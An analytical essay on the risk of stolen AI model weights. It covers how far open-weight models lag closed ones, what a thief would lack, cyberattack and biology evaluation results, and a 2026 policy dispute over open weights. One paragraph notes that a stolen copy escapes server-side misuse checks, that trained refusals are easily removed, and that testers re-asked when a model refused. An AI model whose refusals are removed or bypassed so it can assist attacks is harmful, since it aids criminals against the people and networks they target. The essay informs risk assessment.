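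Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lag by an average of four months in overall ability (published in May 2026) and six to seven months in cyber ability (published in October). In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

| Ability | Measured by | Published in 2026 | Lag |
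|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | Epoch AI | May | 4 months |
| Cyber | AISI | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | September | 4.4 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI | September | About 7 months |
| Cyber | Epoch AI | October | 6 to 7 months |

The lag may be longer than some of these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models prepare them more closely for the public tests.

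For LLaMA, the extra harm from the leak depended on *m*, the number of months until an equally good free model appeared. If open-weight models lag by *L* months and a closed model leaks *a* months after its release, then

*m* = *L* − *a*.

With a lag of six months, a model that leaks two months after release stays ahead for about four months. A model that leaks a year after release adds almost nothing, because equally good ones are already free. But if a thief takes a model three months before its release, *a* is −3 and the lead lasts nine months. Because these measurements start from a closed model's release, theft from inside an AI company is worse than they suggest.

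The same reasoning applies to the need for expensive hardware. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI models within a year. If that continues, someone who can't afford sixteen H100s will soon be able to run an equally good model at home.

Three things could make a leaked model's advantage last much longer. First, open-weight models might never match one of its abilities, perhaps because their developers left the relevant material out of the training data or because a government stopped them from publishing models that failed a safety test. The leaked model would remain the only freely available source of that ability. Second, open-weight developers might stop publishing their best models. Third, closed models might suddenly improve by more than their usual few months' lead. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest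 jumps in cyber ability it had seen, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned that the lag it had measured didn't predict when open-weight models would make the same jump.

### What the thief would be missing

Open-weight models come with a lot of help for running them. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3, Northflank, a cloud company, listed what customers would need to run it: the weights and licence, the model's configuration, the files that convert text into tokens, software that supported its new design, and Moonshot's instructions. According to TechInformed, Moonshot released the weights with a technical report and recommended three programs for running the model.

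A thief who copied only the weights of a secret model would have to replace all of this. Weight files usually list the name and dimensions of each block of numbers, which shows much of the model's structure but not the exact calculations that connect the blocks. Public software handles the parts that most language models have in common. Anything new would take trial and error, as it did for the person who saved OpenAI's files early and couldn't run them.

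vLLM's guide shows how fiddly this can be even with the developer's cooperation. On some AMD chips, the wrong combination of two settings can corrupt Kimi K3's output without producing an error. The recommended setups also use a second, smaller model that guesses several tokens ahead, so that the large one can check them together. Without that smaller model, the thief could still run the large one, but more slowly and at greater cost.

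These obstacles would probably delay a skilled team by days or weeks, and programming agents can do much of the work. They matter more to a lone amateur, at least until somebody else publishes a working program. Binding the weights to the owner's chips would be a much more serious obstacle.

The harness, the software that connects a model to other programs, already seems to have good public replacements. In one of Moonshot's own programming tests, Kimi K3 scored 72.9 with Moonshot's harness and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. In another, it scored 67.5 with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent, a simple public one. These results suggest that most of the ability is in the weights, though a secret model trained with just one private harness might lose more when moved to a different one.

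Some of what the thief leaves behind are safeguards that would have limited their use of the model. AI companies run separate programs on their servers to check requests and answers for signs of misuse, and can ban customers who cause trouble. A stolen copy works without these protections. The refusals a model learned in training do come with the weights, but they are often easy to remove, and AISI had little trouble with them even without removing them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI asked again.

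### What a leaked model could now do

LLaMA's leak caused little documented harm partly because LLaMA couldn't do much harm. The leading models of 2026 can do much more.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) reports that the model completed a full simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result applies to small, badly protected networks that an attacker has already entered.

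The most capable closed models did far better, reaching step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. In a separate test involving flaws in the Chrome browser, they gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. The security company Irregular, which also tested Kimi K3, found that closed models were more reliable over long operations but not much more knowledgeable. A leak of one of those closed models in July would therefore have given attackers abilities that no free model had.

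Open-weight models have improved since then. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, for about $1,000 each. WannaCry's victims had had 59 days to install Microsoft's patch, but an attacker with a model like GLM-5.3 could strike before users have anything to install. Attackers no longer need a stolen closed model to do this, though one would probably do it more reliably or more cheaply.

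The public evidence is less direct for biology. AISI found that leading models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. This suggests that a model could supply some of the expert advice a would-be attacker lacks. The attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, much as the criminals who had Zeus still needed people to move the stolen money. Safely testing how much a model helps someone overcome those obstacles is harder than simulating a network attack.

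The possibility of a single catastrophe changes how much a short lead matters. A leaked model that makes scams slightly easier does a limited amount of damage in four months, and then free models catch up. Suppose instead that a leaked model adds a probability *p* each month of one irreversible disaster. Over *m* months, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

If *p* is 1% and the lead lasts six months, the chance is about 6%. Nobody has a reliable value for *p*, but if it is close to 1%, a lead of a few months is a serious danger. The mild aftermath of the LLaMA leak is not evidence against this.

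### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's release set off an argument in the United States about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta. OpenAI signed later than the others, and Anthropic did not sign (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website.

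Both sides agree that publishing weights can't be undone. The letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei wrote that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". LLaMA's history supports both statements.

They disagree about how much this matters. The signers argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix flaws first. They also argue that many independent researchers will notice problems that one company misses, and that closed models aren't automatically safe, since someone can break into them. They want governments to respond to demonstrated harms and avoid restricting open-weight models too early.

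Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He still opposes banning open-weight models, partly because a ban on their use by American companies wouldn't stop criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, so that decisions about which are too dangerous to release are based on evidence rather than a general rule.

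Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open-weight models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and The Next Web reports that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Amodei wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which he says has helped Chinese developers stay within a few months of American ones. If a crackdown worked, Chinese developers would probably fall further behind, and a stolen American model would stay ahead of theirs for longer.

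The answer may differ between cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, the signers have a reasonable case, because the model that turns a Firefox fix into an attack can also help Mozilla find the flaw earlier. Amodei's argument is stronger for biology, since nobody can send out an update that protects people from a new virus.

Most of the signers' argument doesn't apply to a leak, even for cybersecurity. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with security experts and government authorities before it published Large 4, so defenders had some time to prepare. A leak gives them no warning. It also helps attackers more than defenders, because a hospital or software company would have legal reasons to avoid a stolen model, just as security researchers avoided the leaked Windows code, while a criminal would ignore those reasons.
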